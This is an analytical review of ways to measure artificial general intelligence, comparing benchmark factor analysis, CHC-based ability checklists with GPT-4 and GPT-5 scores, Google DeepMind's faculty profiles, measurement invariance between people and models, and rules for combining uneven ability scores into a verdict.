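Gignac and Szodorai also propose redefining AGI as the shared variance in the performance of AI systems, rather than as a human level of ability. This matches how psychologists use "general intelligence", which they study in people of every level of ability. But on this definition, even a group of pocket calculators could show AGI. The definition is consistent, but it doesn't help determine whether a system can do what people can do.

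### Why a strong factor can hide a jagged profile

Krakauer writes that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about the correlations between benchmarks. But a jagged profile and a very strong general factor can occur together, as these invented percentage scores illustrate.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Remembering last week's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 5 | 0 |
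| Model B | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Model C | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| Model D | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Average person | 40 | 60 | 90 |

Scores in mathematics and visual puzzles correlate perfectly across the four models, so a single factor explains all the variance in both. Yet every model is better than the average person at mathematics and much worse at the puzzles. The correlation does not show this because it depends only on how the models compare with each other. The average model scores 75 in mathematics and 12.5 on the puzzles, and standardising the scores turns both averages into zero. Model D then has a z-score of +1.34 on both tests, so its profile looks even, although it scores 50 points above the average person in mathematics and 40 points below on the puzzles.

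All four models score zero on the memory test, so its standard deviation is zero and its correlation with the other tests can't be calculated. A researcher has to drop the test, which leaves the models' most serious weakness out of the analysis.

Something similar happened in Ilić's study. It began with 60 tests, most of which offered four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Ilić kept only the 22 tests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more. The choice made statistical sense, because random guesses contain no information about ability. But it means the finding that the factor explains 85% of the variance applies only to tests that most of the models could do to some extent.

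Tests also drop out once every leading model gets nearly full marks. Factor analysis therefore works best on abilities that some models have and others lack. It reveals little about the highest and lowest points of a profile, which make it jagged.

Haznitrama and colleagues found both a strong factor and an uneven profile. Besides analysing the ten benchmarks, they gave ten models from 2025 puzzles that require working out a pattern and filling in the missing piece, some made of letters, digits and symbols and others of pictures. GPT-5 solved 54% of the multiple-choice text puzzles, compared with 43% for a group of nine people. It solved about 28% of the picture puzzles, while people in an earlier study averaged 81%. The best model solved about half of the picture puzzles.

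The models' scores on the picture puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with their average on general benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be 0.5. Even a perfect correlation would only mean that models with higher general scores also did better on the puzzles, and all of them could still do worse on the puzzles than most people.

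## Testing AI against a list of human abilities

Correlations between benchmarks show how AI models compare with each other, so they can't test a claim of AGI, which is about how a system compares with people. Testing that claim requires a list of human abilities, a test of each one and a score that counts as human-level. Hendrycks and colleagues published such a list in October 2025, with pass marks and results for two models. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a different list and a more careful way of comparing systems with people, but no results for real systems.

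### Ten abilities and their pass marks

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from CHC theory and divide each into narrower ones worth a few percentage points. They also include tasks that psychologists rarely give to people, such as making a short video or speaking in a voice that doesn't sound robotic. Reasoning counts for 10% of the score, the same as each of the other nine abilities. People's performance on reasoning puzzles is a good guide to their other abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that this holds for AI, so they use the puzzles to measure only reasoning.

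A system earns points by passing tests. The pass marks come from many places, as these examples show.

| Task | Points | Requirement for full points |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | Top grade in two of three subjects in US school exams |
| Pattern puzzles described in words | 2 | 90th percentile of people (the 50th earns 1 point) |
| Avoiding made-up answers | 4 | Made-up answers to fewer than 5% of factual questions |
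| Visual reasoning | 2 | Over 80% on each of five benchmarks |
| Transcribing noisy speech | 2 | Fewer than 12.69% of words wrong, the human rate |
| Writing speed | 1 | At least as fast as the average educated adult |

Most points depend on a fixed pass mark, so a model can improve a great deal without raising its score. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives results for part of SPACE, one of the five visual reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 closed more than half the gap between GPT-4o and people, yet it got no points for visual reasoning. A model gets those points all at once, when it passes the last of the five benchmarks.

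The paper defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, but most well-educated adults would not score 100%. At most about one person in ten reaches the 90th percentile on the pattern puzzles. The mathematics section includes competition problems and multivariable calculus. One memory task requires recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days, which is 14 words from a list of 15. Few people could do that after seeing the list once. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than just someone with a degree. A system could therefore miss several points and still match most graduates.

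### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of the pattern puzzles; adapting when a rule changes |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds; most tasks with images or video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
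| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up answers; two kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; searching a complicated picture; half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgment |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored 0, ten from mathematics and written language, and seven from reasoning. Both models scored low on three abilities that did not depend on new senses or better reasoning, with 0 for storing memories, 4 for retrieving them and 3 for speed.

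GPT-5's zero for memory storage is more serious than its zero for visual reasoning. It could do many visual reasoning tasks, though not well enough to pass, but in a new session it could not remember yesterday's conversation, a phone number or the plot of a story. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia and recommend publishing a system's score for each ability, because a high total can hide such a failure.

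The models lose points for speed partly because of how people use them. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people but is slower at some tasks that involve pictures, sound or using a computer. It sometimes reasons at length about a question that needs no reasoning, and the tests count that time.

### What has changed since GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. Evidence for later models has to come from separate tests of each ability.

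Adaptation has improved the most clearly. GPT-5 got no points for it. The paper links this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. That model would probably earn the point GPT-5 missed, which requires sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

Made-up answers remain a problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave them to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, the benchmark that the definition uses. On a different test, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not get right. At that rate on SimpleQA, it would need to answer about 92% of the questions correctly to keep its wrong answers below 5% of the total. Anthropic's models already made up far fewer answers than OpenAI's in 2025, so this weakness varies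 between companies.

The evidence on vision is less up to date. MindCube tests whether a model can work out how a scene would look from another position, and the definition requires a score above 90% on a small version of it. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. According to Epoch AI, people score about 95% on part of the test and the leading models score far lower. Models also score far below the human average of 82% on SpatialViz-Bench, which tests mental rotation and folding. But Epoch AI copies those results from the original paper and warns that no live leaderboard has the paper's current numbers. The newest models may do much better.

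OpenAI's announcement also calls GPT-6 Astra the leader in computer use and praises its speed. Those claims are relative to other models, whereas the definition compares speed with that of an educated adult. On memory, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* noted in March 2026 that many systems still learned only during training or from the text they were given.

Memory storage is also the only gap that Khoja and Hiscott expected to need a breakthrough. They thought ordinary engineering could close the others. In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

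### Capability contortions

A system can sometimes use a strong ability to get around a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make AI look more general than it is.

Their main example is long context. A language model's context is the text it can use at once, including the conversation so far. A model that stores nothing between sessions can seem to remember last week's meeting if someone pastes in the minutes. The definition excludes this by testing long-term memory in a new session, after the equivalent of at least two days of other experiences.

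The workaround works for a while and then becomes impractical. Suppose an office worker reads and hears 70,000 words a day, and a model has room for 700,000. After two working weeks the context is full, and someone has to decide what to delete. Even before that, the model must process the whole record again to use any part of it, which takes a lot of computation and can make it worse at using the relevant parts. A person learns from those two weeks without having to remember most of the words.

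Search is another example. A model that often makes up facts can look them up instead, which improves its answers while its recall stays poor. But search can't find what was never written down, such as what a user prefers or why a colleague rejected an earlier plan.

For these reasons the definition forbids external tools in its tests of memory, common sense and made-up answers. It allows search for questions on current affairs, since a model can't otherwise know about events after its training. The ban makes sense if the purpose is to find out which abilities a model has. It is harder to defend as part of a definition of AGI, because educated adults write things down and look things up all the time. A system that keeps and consults a reliable notebook without help may be able to do everything a person with a good memory can.

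*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* takes the opposite view and recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal how a system works and the model may be impossible to separate from the rest. The paper acknowledges two drawbacks. The same model seems more intelligent when engineers build better software around it, and a history test with internet access measures searching instead of memory. At a minimum, the paper requires that people in the comparison group get the same tools.

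An adapter, the software that connects a model to a test, can make a large difference to the model's score. The consultancy Noze quotes figures from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, that give GPT-6 Astra 63% on the test but 99% with a new adapter. If the adapter only puts the environment into a form the model can read, 99% is the better measure of the model's reasoning, just as a person who needs glasses should wear them for a written exam. If the adapter also keeps track of what the model has tried, it does part of the task for the model. In either case, anyone who reports the 99% score should mention the adapter.

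A workaround deserves credit to the extent that it covers the same situations as the human ability. Pasting in the minutes of a meeting replaces memory of that meeting only. An automatic note system that still worked after a year, including on matters nobody thought to flag, would replace much more. The two-day delay in the tests is long enough to detect a model with no lasting memory, but too short to distinguish a good note system from one that becomes unusable after a month.

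### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the broad abilities of CHC theory with ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic eight.

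The list draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and theories of how the mind works, which gives it an advantage over a list based on correlations. Factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ, so it would miss one that every healthy person had to the same degree. Researchers can discover such an ability by studying a patient who has lost it, like H.M.

Speed is not on the list, but Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure it separately. They point out that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. This is a reasonable objection to making speed a tenth of an AGI score, because the same model could then score higher by running on faster chips.

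The testing procedure has three stages. Researchers first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, including some that are easy for people but hard for AI. The tasks should be "held out", or unpublished, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. An independent group should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is.

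The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale instead compared a system on each task with people who already had the relevant skill. Under the new procedure, a test of medical knowledge compares the system with ordinary adults, most of whom have never studied medicine. A system can therefore reach a high percentile for knowledge without knowing as much medicine as a doctor.

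The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system below the median (the middle of the sample) on at least one faculty would struggle with some real tasks, and that a system above the median on all ten would do well in many situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further study, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

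Far fewer people score above the median on all ten faculties than on any one of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, compared with one in 1,024 if the scores were uncorrelated. So a system that scored even slightly above the median on every faculty would be more consistent than most people in the sample.

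Researchers can't draw such a profile without good tests, and the paper finds large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it also launched a competition to fill those gaps, hosted on Kaggle, a data-science contest website. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, each entry had to be a benchmark for one of those four faculties or for executive functions. The competition therefore produced new tests rather than AGI scores, and researchers would still have to give each test to a representative sample of adults before using it in a profile.

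### Measurement invariance

A system that outperforms 90% of people on a memory test has a better memory than they do only if the test measures memory in the same way in people and in the system. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they check for it when comparing groups, such as people who took a test in different languages.

Let X be a test score, θ (theta) the ability that the test is supposed to measure, and G the group that a test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every level of ability,

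P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

The left-hand side is the probability that a test-taker with a given ability, in a given group, gets a particular score. The equation means that the group makes no difference once we know the ability. Two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, even if one is a person and the other is a machine.

In factor analysis, the condition becomes easier to check. A score is

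X = τ + λθ + ε

where τ (tau) is the expected score of someone with θ = 0, λ (lambda) is the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds, and ε (epsilon) is whatever is specific to the test, including random error. To compare average abilities in two groups, τ and λ must be the same in both. Suppose that τ is 50 for people and 70 for AI models, and that λ is 10 for both. A score of 70 then means an ability of +2 in a person and 0 in a model. Anyone who used the human scale for both would think that an average model was exceptional.

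Memorised answers can raise τ in this way. For example, if a person and a model can each solve 30% of new puzzles of some kind, the person will get about six right on a test of 20. But if the model saw 15 of the test puzzles with their answers during training, it will get those right and solve 1.5 of the other five on average, for a total of 16.5. A person with that score could solve more than 80% of new puzzles, while the model can still solve only 30%.

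Before comparing τ and λ, psychologists check that the same tests belong together in both groups. Current models may fail even this check. The four CHC abilities that Ilić and Gignac tried to measure in language models did not appear as separate factors. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a model's scores as if they came from a person, but it is not conclusive, because short test batteries sometimes fail to separate the same abilities in people. Nobody can do the check for a system with a completely new design until there are many similar systems to compare.

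### People and models on the same tests

The best direct evidence comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, who gave people and models the same tests and examined their mistakes. In one test, the player has to find all the tokens hidden in a set of boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one. People normally have to remember which boxes they have opened. The models can't store anything between moves, so the researchers gave them a written record of every move.

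Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with it, so most of their errors came from forgetting. The models had the record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on a hard version with pictures. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the picture that contained no new information. A score of 0.63 would suggest a poor memory in a person, but GPT-5 had nothing to remember and scored that low because it struggled to use what was in the picture.

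The pattern puzzles show a similar difference. People found the picture version much easier than the text version, but the models generally did worse on the picture version. If both versions measured one reasoning ability in the same way in people and models, the same version should be easier for both. On the text version, when test-takers had to write the missing piece instead of choosing it from a list, the human average barely changed, while GPT-5 gained 6.5 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 17.5.

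The human samples are very small, but they don't affect the finding that the models did worse with pictures than with text. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that the models struggle with seeing rather than reasoning. They mention an engineer who enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic, a change people would hardly notice, and found that models did much worse.

A more sweeping criticism has much weaker support. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) argues that applying CHC theory to language models is a "category error", like judging the athleticism of a river by its speed. The study tested nine models, one of which seems to be listed twice, on four CHC abilities. It marked each answer twice, once by giving credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, and once by having a language model judge whether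 the answer was correct. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175.

That result mainly shows that exact matching is a bad way to mark wordy answers. A model that answered "The capital of France is Paris" would get no credit if the expected answer was "Paris". A human examiner would mark it correct, and changing the marking rule solves the problem without any need to abandon CHC theory. The two methods agreed much more closely on fluid reasoning, with a correlation of 0.685.

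The paper's results are also inconsistent. Its abstract describes exact-match scores on knowledge as close to zero and, in the next sentence, as 100% for every model. The main table gives 100%, while the judge accepted only 25% to 62% of the same answers. Any competent judge should accept an answer that exactly matches the expected one, so the most likely explanation is an error in the scoring software. Reddy instead treats every answer as a coin toss, calculates odds of about 10¹²⁰ to 1 against eight perfect scores, and concludes that human tests can't measure machines. The coin-toss assumption is wrong for models that know the answers. The study gives no good reason to reject CHC theory for AI, though it shows how a marking rule made for people can go wrong.

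### Replies to the invariance problem

Defenders of human-based tests can deal with memorised answers fairly well. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by task descriptions rather than fixed sets of questions. They usually treat a high score on a public benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write similar new ones. In the example of the 20 puzzles, the model's score would fall from 16.5 to about six on a new set. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets for their own pattern puzzles.

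This flexibility makes the definition harder to exploit but also less precise. Evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, so two evaluators may give the same system different scores. The paper accepts this and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. Outsiders also can't check private tests, so Google DeepMind's procedure calls for an independent audit.

New questions don't solve every problem of invariance. New picture puzzles would still test vision in models and reasoning in people. Varying the format helps more because it can show which part of a task causes the trouble. Hendrycks and colleagues vary the format of pattern puzzles, giving half of the points to a version in words and half to a version in pictures.

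Another defence is that AGI concerns what a system can do, and that its mechanism is irrelevant. Burnell and colleagues deliberately describe what a system accomplishes and not how. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and argue that evaluators don't need to assume any hidden trait called intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks:

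E(M) = Σ q(t) f(t)

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and q(t) is that task's share of the whole range. If a model scores 0.9 on tasks that make up 70% of the range and 0.2 on the rest, its generality is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. This formula doesn't use θ, so it doesn't require θ to mean the same thing in people and machines.

However, somebody has to choose the range of tasks that the formula needs. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that an average is not enough, because one model may fail only on the hardest tasks and another only on trivial ones. They therefore want to know how performance falls as tasks get harder, where difficulty depends on the resources a task requires. But as Moravec noticed, a task that takes a person little effort can take a machine a great deal of computation, so tasks may rank differently in difficulty for people and machines.

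In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding that a machine has the same underlying ability as a person because it gets the same results. Their main case is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues found that on one well-known decision task, other language models predicted people's choices about as well when given a description of the task, without special training. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that Centaur thinks as people do.

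This criticism doesn't apply to someone who claims only that a system can do the tasks on the test. If a system transcribes noisy speech as accurately as people do, it can transcribe speech, regardless of how it does so. The same is true of writing an essay, summarising a film from last week or planning a trip. These tasks are worth doing for their own sake, and performance on a fair sample of them is direct evidence of what the system can do.

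Other tasks on the list, such as completing pattern puzzles or sorting cards by a changing rule, matter only as signs of other abilities. Psychologists use them because people's scores are related to their performance elsewhere. The definition also uses the Stroop task to test how quickly a system can name things. In this task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and they slow down because they can't help reading the word. A system that processes colours and words separately might show no delay, and its score would then not indicate how fast it can name ordinary objects.

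Evaluators need evidence that machines that score well on tasks of this kind also perform well on other things. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, and one that understands people badly to struggle in complicated social situations, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. Evaluators could look for them by giving many different systems the planning tests and a set of long projects, then checking whether the test scores predict which projects succeed.

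## Turning an uneven profile into one verdict

The tests of Hendrycks and colleagues give a system ten scores, so deciding whether it is an AGI requires a rule for combining them into a yes or no. Two people who agree on every score can reach opposite verdicts if only one of them lets strong abilities make up for weak ones.

### Averages, floors and the means in between

Hendrycks and colleagues average the ten scores, so a high score in one ability can fully compensate for a low score in another. GPT-5's scores of 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 average 57, and ten more points for hearing would raise the average as much as ten more points for storing memories. A floor rule allows no compensation because it takes the lowest score as the result. GPT-5 would get 0, however much its other nine scores improved.

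An average also depends on its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights but accept that others could be reasonable. If general knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average can make a system look general when it completely lacks an essential ability. The paper proposes the generalised mean, a formula that can allow more or less compensation:

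AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores matter more. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. A p of −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the average is 50, the geometric mean is 30, the harmonic mean is 18 and the lowest score is 10. For a system with two scores of 50, all four are 50.

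To avoid choosing a single p, Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. This is half the area under the curve of AGI_p:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ AGI_p dp

The table applies these rules to GPT-5's scores, and to the scores it would have if it were better at storing memories and the same at everything else.

| Score for memory storage | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score | Area measure |
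|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GPT-5) | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 58 | 48.5 | 37 | 10 | 48 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 | 30 | 54 |

Fourati's own figures for GPT-5 are a little higher, with a geometric mean of 16 and an area measure of 24. This is partly because Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, which averaged 58, and partly because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny constant, since the formula breaks down at zero when p is negative. The size of the constant is arbitrary, and one a hundred times smaller would lower the geometric mean from 16 to 10. The area measure is less sensitive to this choice, falling only from 24 to 22 if the zero is left unchanged.

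Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage, and concludes that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly increase a system's coherence. The area measure seems to exaggerate this effect. In the table, it more than doubles with the first ten points for memory storage, then rises by only six points with the next twenty. A system that scores 10 out of 100 for memory storage still has severe amnesia, so it is hard to believe that it is twice as general as GPT-5.

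Results from the stricter means also depend on how finely a tester divides the abilities. GPT-5's reasoning score of 70 combines its scores on five skills, including a zero for adapting when a rule changes. Fourati combined the five with a weighted geometric mean and got 19 instead. Adapting has only a tenth of the weight, but a full score on it would have raised the 19 to 76. The same method reduces the scores for hearing (60) and vision (40) to almost zero. A longer list of narrow skills is more likely to contain a zero, so anyone who uses a strict rule also has to justify the list.

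Fourati supports the area measure by pointing out that it is close to the models' scores on other difficult tests. GPT-5's best version scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4, whose area measure is 7, scored about 6% on a collection of hard reasoning problems. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's designers choose how hard to make it, and easier puzzles would have raised GPT-5's score without making the model any more coherent.

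Fourati's objection is a good argument against quoting "57%" as a measure of progress towards AGI. It does not apply to the definition's final verdict, because Hendrycks and colleagues call a system an AGI only if it scores 100%. A system can average 100% only if every score is 100%, so all the rules give the same verdict at that pass mark. If the pass mark is lower, their verdicts can differ. With a pass mark of 95%, for example, a system could score 50% for memory and 100% for everything else and still count as an AGI by its average.

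### Reasons to limit compensation

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which depends on the engine's weakest components. An engine with a blocked fuel line produces little power, however well the other parts work. Fourati makes a similar argument about complex systems in general, and adds that human abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory.

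An engine needs all its main parts at every moment, but a mental task may need only some abilities. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of understanding a document correctly, a 95% chance of reasoning correctly about it and a 10% chance of remembering last month's meeting. Negotiating a long contract requires all three, so the system succeeds 9% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10), although the three figures average 67%. Translating a letter requires only the first, so the system succeeds 95% of the time. If a fifth of its tasks are like the negotiation and the rest are like the translation, it succeeds at 78% of them, but if those proportions are reversed, it succeeds at 26%.

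The engine analogy therefore holds for only some tasks. How much a verdict should let strong abilities make up for a weak one depends on how many tasks need the weak one, which is a fact about the work rather than the mind. A great many tasks probably need memory storage, because most jobs last longer than one conversation.

The evidence from people gives less support to a strict rule than Fourati suggests. H.M. kept an above-average IQ after losing the ability to form lasting memories, so a severe weakness need not lower every other ability. Overlapping tests or a common cause would also produce the positive correlations between abilities (the positive manifold), which Fourati takes to imply that abilities reinforce each other. If a weak memory does impair reasoning, the reasoning score should already be lower, so a rule that deducts extra points for the weak memory may count the same problem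 twice.

School psychologists have long argued about whether a total score means anything when a child's profile is very uneven. *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability* (2007) compared children with even and uneven profiles in three samples, including one of 460 children in special education. Total IQ predicted reading and mathematics results regardless of how uneven the profile was. Using a different test, McGill (2016) found in *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score* that the total strongly predicted school achievement and that the scores for five broad abilities added almost nothing. But *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles in the Wechsler Intelligence Scales* reports that taking account of a child's profile improves the prediction of school performance.

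On balance, these studies favour using the average, at least for predicting how children do at school. But they can't justify using it for a machine that scores zero on an ability. The children's abilities were correlated and the gaps between them were no larger than is normal for people, so a child with a high total was unlikely to lack anything essential. An average works well for people partly because so few of them have profiles like GPT-5's.

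One intelligence test for children already uses a floor rule. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (Schneider and Krüger, 2026) describes the AID 3, a German-language test whose developers see no practical use for an IQ and reject compensation, where high scores make up for low ones. The test's main result is the child's lowest subtest score, or the second lowest if there is reason to distrust the lowest. The examiner also reports the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The developers explain how to calculate an average because institutions ask for one, but they advise against using it.

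The AID 3 is meant to find children who need help, so a floor makes sense. A child who reads badly needs help with reading even if she is brilliant at arithmetic. The more widely used Wechsler test combines subtests into a total IQ. Both tests rest on data from large numbers of children, so psychologists evidently can't decide which rule to use from the data alone.

### Measuring the spread

A third kind of rule looks at how far apart the scores are. For the jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a system's z-scores, Morris and colleagues (2026) give this formula:

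J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ′ − z̄′)² )

N is the number of tasks, zᵢ′ is the clipped z-score on task i, and z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores. Morris and colleagues clip the scores at a limit C. If C is 3, for example, any score above +3 counts as +3 and any score below −3 counts as −3. The two Gemini models' z-scores lie within those limits, so clipping doesn't change their indexes of 1.50 and 0.91.

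Clipping stops one very high score from dominating the index, but it also hides differences among superhuman abilities. A system ten standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and three above it in visual reasoning would have an index of zero, the same as an even system. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. The 99th percentile would put it at 2.3 standard deviations and the 99.9th at 3.1. Neither limit would help distinguish an AGI with superhuman peaks from a superintelligence.

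A system that is equally bad at everything also gets an index of zero, so the index can't serve as a pass mark, and Morris and colleagues propose using it alongside other measures. From the older Gemini model to the newer one, the average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 while the index fell, so the newer model was both better and more even on these tasks. Morris and colleagues describe the level of AGI as a floor with peaks rising above it, and note that a system can be human-level on average without being human-like. If that floor follows Google DeepMind's scale, it can't be the lowest score, because the scale requires a given level of performance on most tasks, not all.

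### Generality as success on everything easy enough

All these rules need someone to divide the mind into abilities first. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) sorts problems by difficulty instead. They consider a system fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, and they treat the height of that level as a separate property, which they call capability.

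They illustrate the difference with two systems that each solve 62.5% of the items in six tasks. By their measure, the more general system is the one that fails only the hard items and is consistently good at the easy ones. The other fails every item of one particular kind, however easy. Grouping the items into tasks hides this failure and makes the less general system look more general, because it solves some items in every task, while the more general one fails two tasks completely.

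Let ψ(h) be the proportion of problems of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Its spread measures how far the curve departs from a sharp step, with complete success below some difficulty and complete failure above it:

S = √( 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ² )

Generality is 1/S. The next table gives the results for four invented systems on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10.

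| Problems the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of those up to 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of those at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| None of those up to 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| All of those up to 2, none above | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

For the second system, the integral of hψ(h) is half of 50, or 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. The first three systems would get the same average score on a test with equally many problems at each difficulty. The last system is weak but perfectly general, like an assistant that can do a wide range of very simple things and nothing else.

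The measure describes one system at a time, so it does not depend on correlations across a population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people a set of maze puzzles, and no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the results. Some people were still very general, meaning that they solved nearly all the easier mazes and failed only the harder ones. A group can also have a strong general factor and still contain a few extreme specialists.

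In another experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but failed easy ones that followed a different pattern. They were highly capable but less general than most of the people. People complain about this kind of unevenness in AI systems, and the measure detects it without a list of abilities.

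Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how difficult each problem is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 flower-classifying programs using two measures of difficulty, and a different program was the most general under each. The choice matters even more when comparing people with machines. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to define difficulty by the resources a problem requires, such as memory or computation. Under that definition, because of Moravec's paradox, a machine that proves theorems but misreads a simple picture may be failing only at the harder task, which would not count against its generality. If difficulty means difficulty for people, the same machine is very narrow.

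### Applying the rules to people

If most educated adults would fail a rule for AGI, the rule requires more than human generality. Suppose again that ten abilities follow the bell curve and that each pair correlates at 0.5. There is then a simple way to derive the earlier figure that one person in 11 is above the median on all ten.

Each z-score is then √0.5 × G + √0.5 × Sᵢ, where G is a part that all ten abilities share and Sᵢ is specific to ability i. The score is above the median if G is greater than −Sᵢ, so someone is above the median on all ten if their G is greater than all ten numbers from −S₁ to −S₁₀. Those ten numbers and G are independent and follow the same bell curve, so each of the eleven is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that G is the largest is therefore 1 in 11. With 20 abilities it would be 1 in 21.

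*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a system as having "significant cognitive weaknesses" if it falls below the median on at least one of the paper's ten faculties. Ten out of eleven people would also have such weaknesses by that standard, because they fall below the median on at least one faculty.

The same assumptions give the share of people who would pass other floors.

| Every one of ten scores must be above | Share of people who pass |
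|---|---|
| Three standard deviations below average | 99% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 87% |
| One standard deviation below average | 46% |
| The median | 9% |
| The 99th percentile | About 1 in 100,000 |

The figures fit reasonably well with the counts from healthy Swiss adults, who were scored on 20 measures rather than ten. Of these adults, 83% had no score below the 2nd percentile (about two standard deviations below average), and 27% had none below the 16th (about one). The last row shows why no practical sample could contain many people who match a system at the 99th percentile on everything.

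If ten abilities correlate at 0.5, a person who is average overall will typically have a lowest score about 1.1 standard deviations below average, equivalent to an IQ of 84. With more abilities, the lowest score would be lower. A machine's lowest score should therefore be compared with people's lowest scores on the same number of tests, rather than with the average score on one test.

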